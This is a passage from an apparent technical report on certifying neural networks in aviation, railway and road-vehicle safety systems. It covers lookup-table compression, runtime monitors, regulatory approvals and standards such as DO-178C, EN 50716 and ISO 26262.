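However, real aircraft also fly between grid points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At the longest range in the table, 56,000 feet, a shift of 4.5 degrees misplaces the other aircraft sideways by about 4,400 feet. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points instead of rounding.

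Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier hybrid for ACAS Xu that dealt with this by proof. The hybrid's developers divided a reduced set of situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Where a proof failed, they stored the table's answer for that box. This gives a guarantee between the grid points too, but the developers did it for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach.

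The sizes in the table are also smaller than full ACAS Xu would need. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of situations for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS has.

Reviewers of such a system can ignore the weights, but they have to understand the table, the rounding and the program that searches the error list. "Correct" here means that the system agrees with the table. The table's designers can use conventional analysis and simulation to determine whether the table itself keeps aircraft apart.

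### Where no simple check exists

The safety net works because the network is a compressed version of a complete table of right answers. No such table exists for camera images, so a monitor for a camera network needs another way to detect wrong answers. A program that could always determine whether an image contains a pedestrian would itself be a pedestrian detector.

A network's output can be partly checked. In a vision-based landing system, for example, a network may locate the corners of the runway. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) mentions earlier work that tests whether these points are geometrically consistent. If three corners fit a runway seen from a certain position and the fourth does not, there is an error. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes a similar system that adapts a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver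 compares redundant signals to find a faulty one.

Such a check catches errors only when they make the points inconsistent with each other. If the network picks out all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the points are consistent, so the check misses the error and the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway. A satellite position could reveal the mistake, but the monitor would then depend on satellite navigation, which a camera system may be meant to replace when the signal fails.

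The landing system in *LARD 2.0* also estimates the uncertainty of its results, so a monitor can reject doubtful ones. Developers have to calibrate these estimates on example data. If the examples contain no snow, the system may estimate low uncertainty for a wrong result in snow, and the monitor will accept it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance* therefore proposes monitoring the features that the network computes internally, but acknowledges that deep networks cannot yet be fully explained. Developers would need to understand the network to build such a monitor, and runtime assurance was supposed to make that unnecessary.

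### Where no safe fallback exists

Even with a perfect monitor, the system needs something safe to switch to. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and the sign detector can safely mark its output as invalid because the crew is still looking out of the window. If nobody were looking, suppressing up to one output in 20 could be more dangerous than some of the errors the monitor prevents.

A collision-warning system cannot simply stop issuing advisories when its monitor flags a possible error, because an aircraft on a collision course needs an advisory within seconds. The safety net replaces the wrong advisory with the right one, which again requires the table.

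For a camera-guided landing, the usual fallback is to climb away and try again. That works if the monitor reacts early enough, the engines respond and there is fuel for another approach. On the second approach, the network will process images of the same runway in similar light, so the monitor may reject its output again. If there is no pilot and no other landing aid, the aircraft will eventually have to land using the system its monitor rejected.

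## What aviation authorities have accepted

The neural networks that have progressed furthest with aviation authorities all advise pilots rather than fly the aircraft. An authority may study a system with a company purely as research. In a certification project, the authority and the company first agree on a method, meaning the evidence the company will supply. The authority then examines that evidence and may approve the product, and only then can operators put it into service.

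According to Daedalean, the FAA published a 140-page report in 2022 after a joint research project that included flight tests of the company's camera-guided landing system. One aim was to find out whether the W-shaped learning assurance process could satisfy the FAA's intent for future certification policy. Another was to assess the system as a backup for other navigation equipment, which would make it a low-risk first use of AI. The project informed policy but did not certify the system.

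### A network that recommends cruise levels

Collins Aerospace has an agreed method for a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an altitude to the pilots. The best altitude changes during a flight because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel and the wind varies with height. A conventional algorithm can calculate it but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer, who works for Collins.

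This network does a job that engineers already know how to program, whereas nobody can write out the rules for recognising an airport sign. The slow algorithm can run on the ground and supply the right answer for any combination of inputs, so engineers can produce as many test cases as they like. If the network handled 4.6 million cases without an unacceptable error, engineers could be 99% confident that its rate of such errors was below one in a million, provided the cases matched the mix of conditions on real flights. The same test for a camera network would require people to check the labels on 4.6 million images.

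Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm, rated Level D. If the network suggests 35,000 feet when 37,000 would be better, the aircraft burns more fuel than necessary. The pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion, and they normally need air traffic control's permission to change altitude.

Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

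- the network's design and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and how it trained the network, including the tools and settings
- test results on whether the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The FAA uses issue papers to settle questions on a particular project that its general guidance doesn't cover. This one applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

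Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the project that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms, which goes a little further than their evidence. The agreement establishes what Collins has to show, but Collins would still need the FAA to approve equipment containing the network, and someone would need approval to install that equipment in an aircraft. The paper, written in 2025, reports neither approval.

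### Runway-overrun alerts

The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has a Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System, certified in Europe for the E-Jet E2 family, that warns pilots if the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) explains that the system uses the aircraft's speed, mass, flap setting and braking capacity, as well as the state of the runway, and updates its assessment throughout the final approach. After a warning, the crew can abandon the landing or, after touchdown, change how they brake.

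Here too, engineers can calculate roughly what the answer should be. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second squared needs about 1,225 metres to stop. If a wet runway reduces the braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 1,630 metres. With 1,500 metres of runway left, the system should warn only in the second case.

ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation authority, announced on 29 December 2025 that it had approved such a system for an Embraer aircraft. Embraer used frozen multilayer perceptrons, the standard layered kind of network, because they calculate quickly and need little memory. The system can only warn the pilots, not move the controls. ANAC issued a special condition for the approval, which is an extra requirement that an authority adds when existing rules do not adequately cover a new feature.

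In July 2026, EASA approved Embraer's system for the E-Jet E2 family of regional airliners, which allows European operators to use it. However, ANAC's announcement does not name the aircraft with the neural network. *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) mentions "predictive algorithms" but not a neural network, and Le Journal de l'Aviation does not mention a network either. The dates also do not quite match, since Le Journal puts the Brazilian approval of the E2 system in 2026.

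Another candidate is Embraer's Praetor 600E business jet, which also has a runway-overrun system. Pro Pilot's *Next‑generation Praetor 600E earns triple certification from ANAC, FAA, and EASA* reports that all three authorities have certified it. If the network is in either aircraft, EASA has approved it. This fits Dubois's earlier report, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, that EASA's first AI approvals might be for runway-overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection. So EASA has probably approved a neural network, though the public record does not prove it.

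None of these announcements gives the system's assurance level. If the system is Level C, Brazil has already approved a network at a level where DO-178C requires low-level requirements and their traces. The approval sets much less of a precedent if the system is Level D.

### Traffic detection

Daedalean's traffic-detection system is the clearest case at Level C. It uses cameras to spot other aircraft, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their position. Engineers have no slower algorithm that gives the right answer for every image, so the evidence depends much more on the training and test data.

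According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the system at the same time. A Daedalean brochure (2022) announced a launch in 2023. By June 2025, however, the authorities had completed only two of their four audits, and AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean expected certification by the end of that year. If the audits followed the usual order, the remaining two concerned the test results and the finished product.

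Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave the same target in an interview with Scerri (2025), *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*. He said Daedalean locks the network before installing it, so the network cannot learn in flight, but the company can load improved versions from time to time. Each improved version would again raise the question of how much of the earlier evidence still counts.

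In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. The year has since ended, and there still appears to be no public report that Daedalean's system has been approved. Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026) reports that Destinus has bought the company.

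The two networks that speed up a calculation therefore raised an easier technical question than the one that interprets images, but three cases are too few to show that this explains their different progress. The difference may also reflect that Daedalean is a young company and applied to two authorities at once, for a function that the rules classify as more serious than Collins's.

### The limits on what applicants can propose

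Soon after the Avidyne application, EASA set out its legal approach in *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition linked to the rules for small aeroplanes. It requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper on machine learning, which has no legal force by itself. EASA said the special condition was needed because the existing rules did not adequately cover explainability or the ethical assessment of AI. The special condition lists DO-178C among its reference material, so the new objectives add to the existing software standard.

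Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under this approach, EASA will initially accept only networks trained before deployment on labelled examples, and no learned components at Level A or B. They attribute the exclusion to the industry's limited operational experience with machine learning and its lack of accepted assurance techniques. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 also excludes Levels A and B. The committee writing it, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on any guidance for those levels.

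EASA does not lower a network's level because of the system around it, which makes this ceiling stricter. Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the safety assessment assigns the steering function Level B. An engineer might put a simple conventional monitor around the network and argue that the network itself now needs only Level C. DO-178C's companion guidance on systems allows such arguments for conventional components under certain conditions. Under EASA's rule, the network stays at Level B, which is above the ceiling, so EASA will not consider it.

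EASA also classifies AI systems by how they divide work between people and machines, using levels that are easy to confuse with assurance levels. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person and may make decisions under supervision, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human involvement. Traffic detection is Level 1 because it only informs the pilot, but it needs assurance level C because of what could happen if it fails.

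The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles but no formal ceiling. The FAA favours starting with narrow functions, such as Level D advice, and with models that do not change in service. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of the roadmap, the FAA also expects applicants to show that AI decisions trace to requirements and that people can "understand or oversee" them in some form. Applied strictly, the traceability expectation would exclude most networks, because developers can trace a network's overall task to a requirement but not its individual decisions. The Collins agreement suggests that the FAA does not apply it so strictly, at least at Level D.

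### Rules still in preparation

Neither authority yet has a general standard for learned components that does what DO-178C does for conventional software. The table shows the position in late 2026. Its dates come from EASA, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), and Bezzecchi and colleagues. For ED-324, it also uses EUROCAE's annual report and the target date Zietsman gives.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
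|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Published in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026. EASA had yet to respond in September |
| EASA's second proposal | How the general requirements apply in each area of aviation | Still to come |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published for comment in June 2026 |
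| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for supervised learning at Levels C and D | In development. Target moved from mid-2026 to December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Principles for introducing AI | Published in 2024. The FAA settles details project by project |

EASA is working to a legal timetable because the European Union's AI Act requires it to bring AI into its aviation rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried ED-324 would come too late to support this work. EASA also wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to draw on experience from real certification projects, of which there are still few.

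The FAA worries that the draft gives too much weight to the development process and too little to the finished model. If this leads the two authorities to recognise different standards, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one network. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. They suggest joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which each authority accepts some of the other's findings. Daedalean's parallel application is an early test of such cooperation.

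### The Overarching Properties

As an alternative, the Overarching Properties replace DO-178C's long list of objectives with three claims, called intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that any part the specification does not require does no unacceptable harm. Applicants choose their own evidence and must argue that it supports each claim.

The cruise-level function shows how such an argument might go:

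1. **Intent.** Engineers and pilots agree what makes an altitude the best one, for instance that it saves fuel and is within the aircraft's capability. The slow algorithm puts this into precise form.
2. **Correctness.** The developers compare the network with the slow algorithm across the full range of weights, winds and temperatures, and show that the differences are small enough.
3. **Innocuity.** Nobody can point to the weights that the specification does not require. But the developers can limit the harm that any of them could do. A short conventional program could reject altitudes that the aircraft cannot safely fly, and the pilots would judge the rest.

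The third step succeeds because even a strange hidden rule in the network would waste only some fuel. It fails for traffic detection because a network that has learned to overlook white gliders against snowy mountains could lead to a collision, and the pilot may not have seen the glider either. The developers would need to show that the network contains no such rule, and they have no reliable way to do so. The Overarching Properties therefore make it easier to see what evidence is missing, but they do not supply it.

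Engineers also disagree about whether three broad claims can replace a long list of objectives. The list is easier to audit, because two auditors can agree from a trace table that a requirement has no code traced to it. With the Overarching Properties, they have to judge whether an argument is convincing. But the three claims resemble the explicit, evidence-backed claims that the National Research Council's committee recommended.

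### What changes at each level

The FAA gave up very little by accepting Collins's method at Level D, because the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply at that level. The developers of an ordinary Level D program can leave its design out of the approved data, but the FAA required Collins to describe the network's structure, its training data and how it was trained. The FAA also wanted a special agreement, although Dmitriev and colleagues had argued that Level D networks need no new regulations. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

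The weak point at Level D is the rating, which often depends on a pilot noticing bad advice. EASA warns in its 2026 conference paper that people may trust an AI system too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots when it rated MCAS, and the assumption was wrong. The rating looks safe for cruise-level suggestions, because a pilot who accepted every one that looked reasonable would mostly waste fuel. The assumption would matter more for a network used to show a taxiing crew whether a runway entrance is open.

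Level C adds objectives for tracing and reviewing the design, and the runway sign classifier could not meet all of them. Learning assurance instead provides evidence about data, training and error rates, but it lacks the step that would expose functions the requirements don't call for.

EASA's paper nevertheless states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and on the web page for its first proposed rules, the agency says it expects them to maintain the current level of safety. These statements are consistent with a weaker requirement for design understanding, because they concern the result that EASA wants. The tolerable failure rates are the same whether or not the aircraft has a network, and EASA also asks for additional evidence and controls. That these will achieve the same safety is a prediction, which the agency does not yet have the service record to test. Its paper acknowledges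 that developers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, the method they use for conventional systems.

The prediction is more plausible at Level C than at higher levels, because direct evidence can make up for more of what is missing. A fleet that could complete a failure-free test for major failures (Level C) in four months would need 34 years to complete one for hazardous failures (Level B). This difference is a reason to set the ceiling at Level C, though the authorities do not cite it as theirs and do not require such a test at that level.

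EASA's guidance and the draft standard allow no substitute for the missing design evidence at Levels A and B. If learning assurance were already equivalent to conventional assurance, EASA would have less reason to stop at Level C, so this limit counts against equivalence. Someone who believes the two are equivalent could reply that even a sound new method should first be proven where failures do less harm, which is the logic of the FAA's step-by-step approach.

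But experience at the lower levels can only partly justify using networks at higher ones, because it cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Authorities accept conventional Level A software largely on evidence about its requirements, design and code. To approve a network at that level, they would need comparably strong evidence about what the network has learned, and the committee writing ED-324 has not yet agreed on what that evidence should be.

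## Railways: standards and approvals

There appears to be no public report of a railway authority approving a neural network in a safety function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 paper on railway uses of AI, states that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. The European standard for railway software advises against machine learning at every safety integrity level but does not ban it. European law also lets developers compare a new system with the human driver it would replace.

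### Integrity levels and tables of techniques

Railway software standards are based on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, adapted it for railways in several parts, including EN 50128 for software and EN 50129 for the safety of signalling equipment. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), known as EN 50716, replaced EN 50128. Countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

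EN 50716 has five levels for software, from Basic Integrity up to SIL 4. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously once every 100 million to one billion hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes this as one failure in 100,000 years, which matches only the strict end of the range, since the other end is about one failure in 11,000 years.

The tolerable rate for SIL 3 is ten times higher than for SIL 4, yet developers must use the same software techniques for both. SIL 1 and SIL 2 also share a set of techniques. As in aviation, no calculation connects the software evidence to the failure rate.

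DO-178C lists objectives and mostly leaves the methods to developers, whereas EN 50716 has tables that rate techniques for each level.

| Rating | What developers must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Use the technique |
| Highly recommended | Use it, or record why they chose an alternative |
| Recommended | Consider it as part of a package |
| No recommendation | Decide for themselves |
| Not recommended | Avoid it, or record why they used it |

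The tables also give approved combinations. If a team uses one, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the team applied it correctly. A team that uses a different combination has to justify it.

### What SIL 4 requires

At SIL 4, traceability is mandatory, so developers must link each requirement to the design, the design to the code, and both requirements and design to the tests. One requirement might be that a program may turn a signal green only if the track ahead is empty and the points, the movable rails that direct a train, are locked.

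If developers can't trace part of the software to a requirement, they must show that it has no bearing on safety. This could allow them to keep an untraceable line of code that writes to a maintenance log. They couldn't justify a neural network's weights this way, because the weights can't be individually traced to requirements and together they determine the output.

For coverage at SIL 4, developers usually test both outcomes of every branch, plus either the conditions within each decision or the flow of data through the program. They may instead cover the paths through the code or justify another measure. IEC 61508 lists MC/DC, but EN 50716 does not name it. With any of these measures, coverage of the code that runs a neural network gives little information about what the network has learned.

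Design reviews are highly recommended at every level. At SIL 4, developers normally combine tests and coverage with either formal proof or static analysis (examining the code without running it). The people who verify each stage cannot be its designers or programmers. A validator has to authorise the release and, at SIL 3 and 4, must not report to the project manager.

From SIL 1 upwards, an independent assessor also judges whether the software is fit for its purpose. The assessor can see every project document, attend tests and ask for more verification. This could give the assessor a fuller view than an aviation authority gets from sampling a project at four audits. However, the supplier may appoint the assessor, and may even employ them, as long as they are organisationally separate from the project team. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were in a somewhat similar position.

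### The safety case

The software evidence is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) sets out the structure of a safety case. It replaces the 2018 edition of EN 50129, although conflicting national standards can remain until May 2029.

A supplier can write a generic safety case for a signalling computer, then a specific one for each station where a railway installs it. The specific case refers to the generic one and covers local details such as the track layout. Other countries can accept the generic case, which saves repeating the work.

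Safety evidence would be harder to reuse for a neural network. Engineers can list what changes when they install a signalling computer at a new station, but an obstacle detector trained on German railways might depend on features of German scenery that nobody has identified. The supplier would probably need new test data for each country, and perhaps for each line.

### What the standards say about machine learning

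IEC 61508, which people often cite as advising against AI, covers it in an entry titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so the entry concerns software that corrects faults, not networks that look for obstacles. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1.

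According to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), EN 50128 mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to forecast and correct faults and plan maintenance, and only for SIL 0, the lowest safety integrity level. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* concluded that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on the subject. These older standards therefore provide weak support for a general rule against neural networks.

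EN 50716 is much clearer. Its table for software architecture has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which it rates as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It makes no recommendation for Basic Integrity. An annex describes four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving:

- The training data may omit situations that occur in practice.
- Testers cannot tell how much of the trained software they have covered, or make up for gaps by analysing its structure.
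- Training only approximates the intended function, so developers have to check that the network has learned the right one.
- A tiny change to an image can change the answer, partly because the network learns correlations rather than causes.

The annex adds that no generally recognised good practice has emerged. Under the annex, developers are expected to keep using conventional methods for the software around the trained network and to supplement them for the network itself.

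A team could still record its reasons for using a network, and the assessor could accept them. Traceability is the harder obstacle at SIL 3 and 4, because it is mandatory and the standard has no version of it for learned behaviour. At SIL 1 and 2, traceability is only highly recommended, so the team could try to justify an alternative there as well.

CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to EN 50716, adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, says one aim is to clarify that the table applies to safety-related functions and not strictly to support tools. An AI coding assistant would therefore come under the rules for tools, while a network that detects obstacles would presumably keep its current rating. CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027.

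### A classification for learned components

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have tried to fill the gap in IEC 61508 with a technical report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469. The report gives guidance rather than requirements. It sorts the parts of an AI system into three classes according to whether engineers have suitable methods for checking them.

| Class | Methods available | Example |
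|---|---|---|
| I | Existing safety standards are enough | Software libraries that do a network's arithmetic |
| II | Existing standards fall short, but engineers can identify additional methods | A road vehicle's camera network |
| III | No known set of methods reduces the risk enough | Some deep learning models |

The report also grades how the system uses AI. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and Level B covers AI used only during development. Level C covers AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, and Level D covers AI that is isolated from the safety function. The model may keep learning in service only at Level D.

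For Class II, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that support each one, and set criteria for accepting the results. In the camera example, one property is "specifiability", which includes how to specify what a pedestrian looks like. The suggested evidence includes having two people label each image and a third relabel a random 10%. This approach is close to EASA's learning assurance and leaves the same gap in design understanding.

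The line between Classes II and III is also hard to draw because it depends on whether the additional methods reduce the risk enough, which an assessor needs to find out. The report puts the camera network in Class II because suitable methods are available, without measuring the risk that would remain. Its classification table does not show which classes are acceptable at each SIL.

A planned technical specification, TS 22440, would turn this guidance into requirements. The German standards body DIN's project description, *Artificial intelligence*, says that the first part will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Developers would use it alongside existing standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the third part, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed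 in April 2026.

### Three routes in European law

European law requires a risk assessment for a train's control equipment under Regulation 402/2013, known as the common safety method. The regulation gives three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and applicants can combine them. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain how the regulation could apply to obstacle detection. They work at a research centre of Germany's federal railway authority but do not speak for it.

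Following a code of practice works for the conventional software around a neural network, but not yet for the network itself, because EN 50716 advises against using neural networks and recognises no good practice for them.

Tagiew and Balaji argue that when a system is assessed by comparing it with one already in use, the reference system can be a human driver. The reference must have a proven, acceptable level of safety, similar functions and interfaces, and similar operating and environmental conditions. They report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to a human eye. If a detector uses other kinds of sensor, the applicant needs another reference system or another route to approval, and the result must be at least as safe as the driver.

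*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) explicitly estimates the risk for freight trains with nobody on board. It combines redundant detection channels and calculates a lower chance of failure by assuming that they fail independently. As with the two airport-sign networks, the channels may share blind spots, in which case the true chance of failure would be higher than calculated.

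Comparing a camera network with a driver looks like the most practical approach, because the target is based on how well drivers already perform rather than on the failure rate of an ideal machine.

### How well drivers detect obstacles

In German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji cite, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres and a car at 300 metres in daylight. At night, they noticed either at less than 60 metres. A train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour and slowing by 1 metre per second squared needs almost a kilometre to stop, so a driver who sees someone on the track often cannot avoid a collision. An analysis of accidents in one European region estimated that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% overall.

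This is much less demanding than SIL 4 seems to imply. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* argues that obstacle detection leaves "no room for errors", whereas Tagiew and Balaji reply in effect that no vision system will be completely accurate and that an authority needs a target it can test. Their position fits the law better, since railways already accept the limits of human drivers, but engineers first have to measure those limits.

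Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a coloured cube on or near a straight track. The researchers recorded reaction times and distances while varying the speed, the train protection system, and the size and contrast of the cubes.

These data are more useful for setting a target for reaction time than for miss rate. The published results do not say how many cubes the drivers missed. Even if they had missed none, 711 independent trials would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate was below about one in 240. The drivers also knew they were looking for cubes, while obstacles on a real journey are rare and unexpected.

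Matching drivers' average performance would not be enough to show that a network is safe. A network might detect obstacles farther away than a driver can at night but fail to recognise a fallen tree covered in snow. Every train using that network would have the same fault, whereas one driver's lapse does not spread to other drivers. An assessor would have to compare performance in each important condition, and might still miss conditions that nobody thought to include.

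### Perception projects and their safety arguments

The German research project safe.trAIn aimed to create a safety case for a driverless regional train on open track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) illustrates its approach for one component, a network that identifies the track pixels in camera images. The method starts from known problems with AI, such as wrong labels, unrealistic synthetic images and lack of robustness. For each problem, developers set a goal, derive verifiable requirements, and collect evidence that they have met those requirements.

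The list of problems gives an assessor something definite to check. But the argument covers only those problems, and the example covers only one of many components. The example shows how to build part of a safety case, but an authority would need much more before accepting a whole one.

Other projects add conventional checks. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a Thales case study of a train moving around a rail yard, in which a network recognises signs and obstacles and a conventional program decides how to move. A monitor checks the signs the network reports. It can reject a wrong sign but cannot find one the network missed, so the project relies on systematic testing for missed signs.

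*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) shows how difficult it can be to make such a train both safe and useful. In simulations without extra checks, every run was safe, but the network reported so many false stop signals that the train always stopped early and made no progress. The researchers then gave the system a list of known signal positions. The share of safe runs fell to between 63% and 83% in the three versions with this list, because the train could run past a missed stop signal.

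### Why signalling can do without learning

A signalling program receives a limited set of facts, such as whether a track section is occupied and which way the points are set. Engineers can write down which combinations allow a train to proceed and then test the rules or prove them correct, so they have little reason to train a neural network for this. EN 50716 describes machine learning as valuable where truth tables and logical formulas cannot fully specify the requirements.

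Driverless metros also avoid most of the perception problem. Physical barriers keep people and objects off the track, so the train does not have to recognise them from a distance. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) lists the additional tasks a main-line train would have to perform, including estimating the distance to an obstacle, working out whether it is in the train's path and predicting where a person intends to go.

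Railways cannot put barriers along every main line, so an automated train has to recognise obstacles. Conventional sensors such as radar may detect an object, but the train also has to distinguish a person on the track from a bush beside it. Engineers cannot write rules for recognising obstacles in an image, just as they cannot for airport signs. Developers therefore want to use machine learning for obstacle recognition, the part of driving that existing standards are least able to assess.

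## Road vehicles: standards and approvals

Neural networks already steer and brake cars on public roads, including some with nobody in the driver's seat. Road law has never included a test of software design like aviation's, so carmakers did not have to make these networks meet one. The industry's own standard, ISO 26262, has similar requirements, but it is voluntary.

### How ISO 26262 sets the level

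Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E1 to E4, describes how often the car is in a situation where the failure could do harm. Controllability runs from C1, where almost any driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not. The standard gives the resulting ASIL in a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the highest level. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

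*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) rates two hazards of an emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. It rates missing a pedestrian as very severe, although the driver can still brake, and needless braking as slightly less severe, although the driver can hardly counteract it. If we translate the ratings for the missed pedestrian as S3 and C1 and those for needless braking as S2 and C3, and assume the highest exposure for both, the missed pedestrian is ASIL B and the needless braking is ASIL C.

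Without a driver, nobody can step in when the network misses a pedestrian. The controllability rating becomes C3, the total rises to 10, and the same network in the same car needs ASIL D. Aviation grades a failure by its effect, but the road standard also lowers the required level when a person can step in, so a driver-assistance system can have a much lower level than a driverless one.

ISO 26262 requires developers to trace each safety requirement to its source, to the design and to the tests. It also rates coverage and review methods at each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) as highly recommended (++), recommended (+) or having no recommendation for or against (o).

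| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |
| Walk-through (the author explains the work to colleagues) | ++ | + | o | o |
| Inspection (a formal review with set roles and checklists) | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |

At ASIL D, the safety assessor must be independent of the department that made the product but may work for the same company.

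### Which methods apply to a network

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard, 34 of which apply to individual software units. They checked whether each of the 34 would work for a learned component. Some work unchanged, such as testing values at the edges of a range. Others need adapting, including the walk-through, since an author cannot explain a network's weights line by line. About 14 of the 34 (40%) do not apply. The highly recommended techniques that carry over are mostly for the lower ASILs.

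The count gives every technique equal weight, though they differ greatly in importance. One of the inapplicable techniques forbids using a variable name for two purposes. Ignoring that rule does no harm in a network, but being unable to review the network's logic is a serious problem. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the intent of each technique, so that developers could satisfy that intent in another way. They also argued that it may be impossible to specify fully what a pedestrian looks like, and proposed partial rules instead. For example, a conventional program could reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

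Their count assumes that engineers use learning only for individual units and connect the units with conventional code. They advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, because such a system has no stable parts for an assessor to check separately. Tesla took the opposite approach, announcing in 2024 that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code in its city-driving software.

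A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the requirements in Part 6 one by one, adapting some and adding others. It said that the understanding of how to use machine learning safely was still at an early stage.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. But a detector can miss a pedestrian with snow behind them even when no component has broken and the code has run as written. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm like this, caused by insufficiencies in the intended function. Borg and colleagues explain that engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and change the function where the risk is too high. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones. They can stop when they estimate that the remaining unknown scenarios are unlikely enough.

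This approach suits neural networks better than a list of coding rules does. But the final estimate is about situations nobody has thought of, so it has the same weakness as any test-based claim about rare failures.

ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, applies the two earlier standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, testing, monitoring in service and the argument that connects them. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers whole autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but largely lets the developer choose the methods and pass marks. None of these documents requires developers to explain why each weight in a neural network has the value it does.

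### A published safety case for a pedestrian detector

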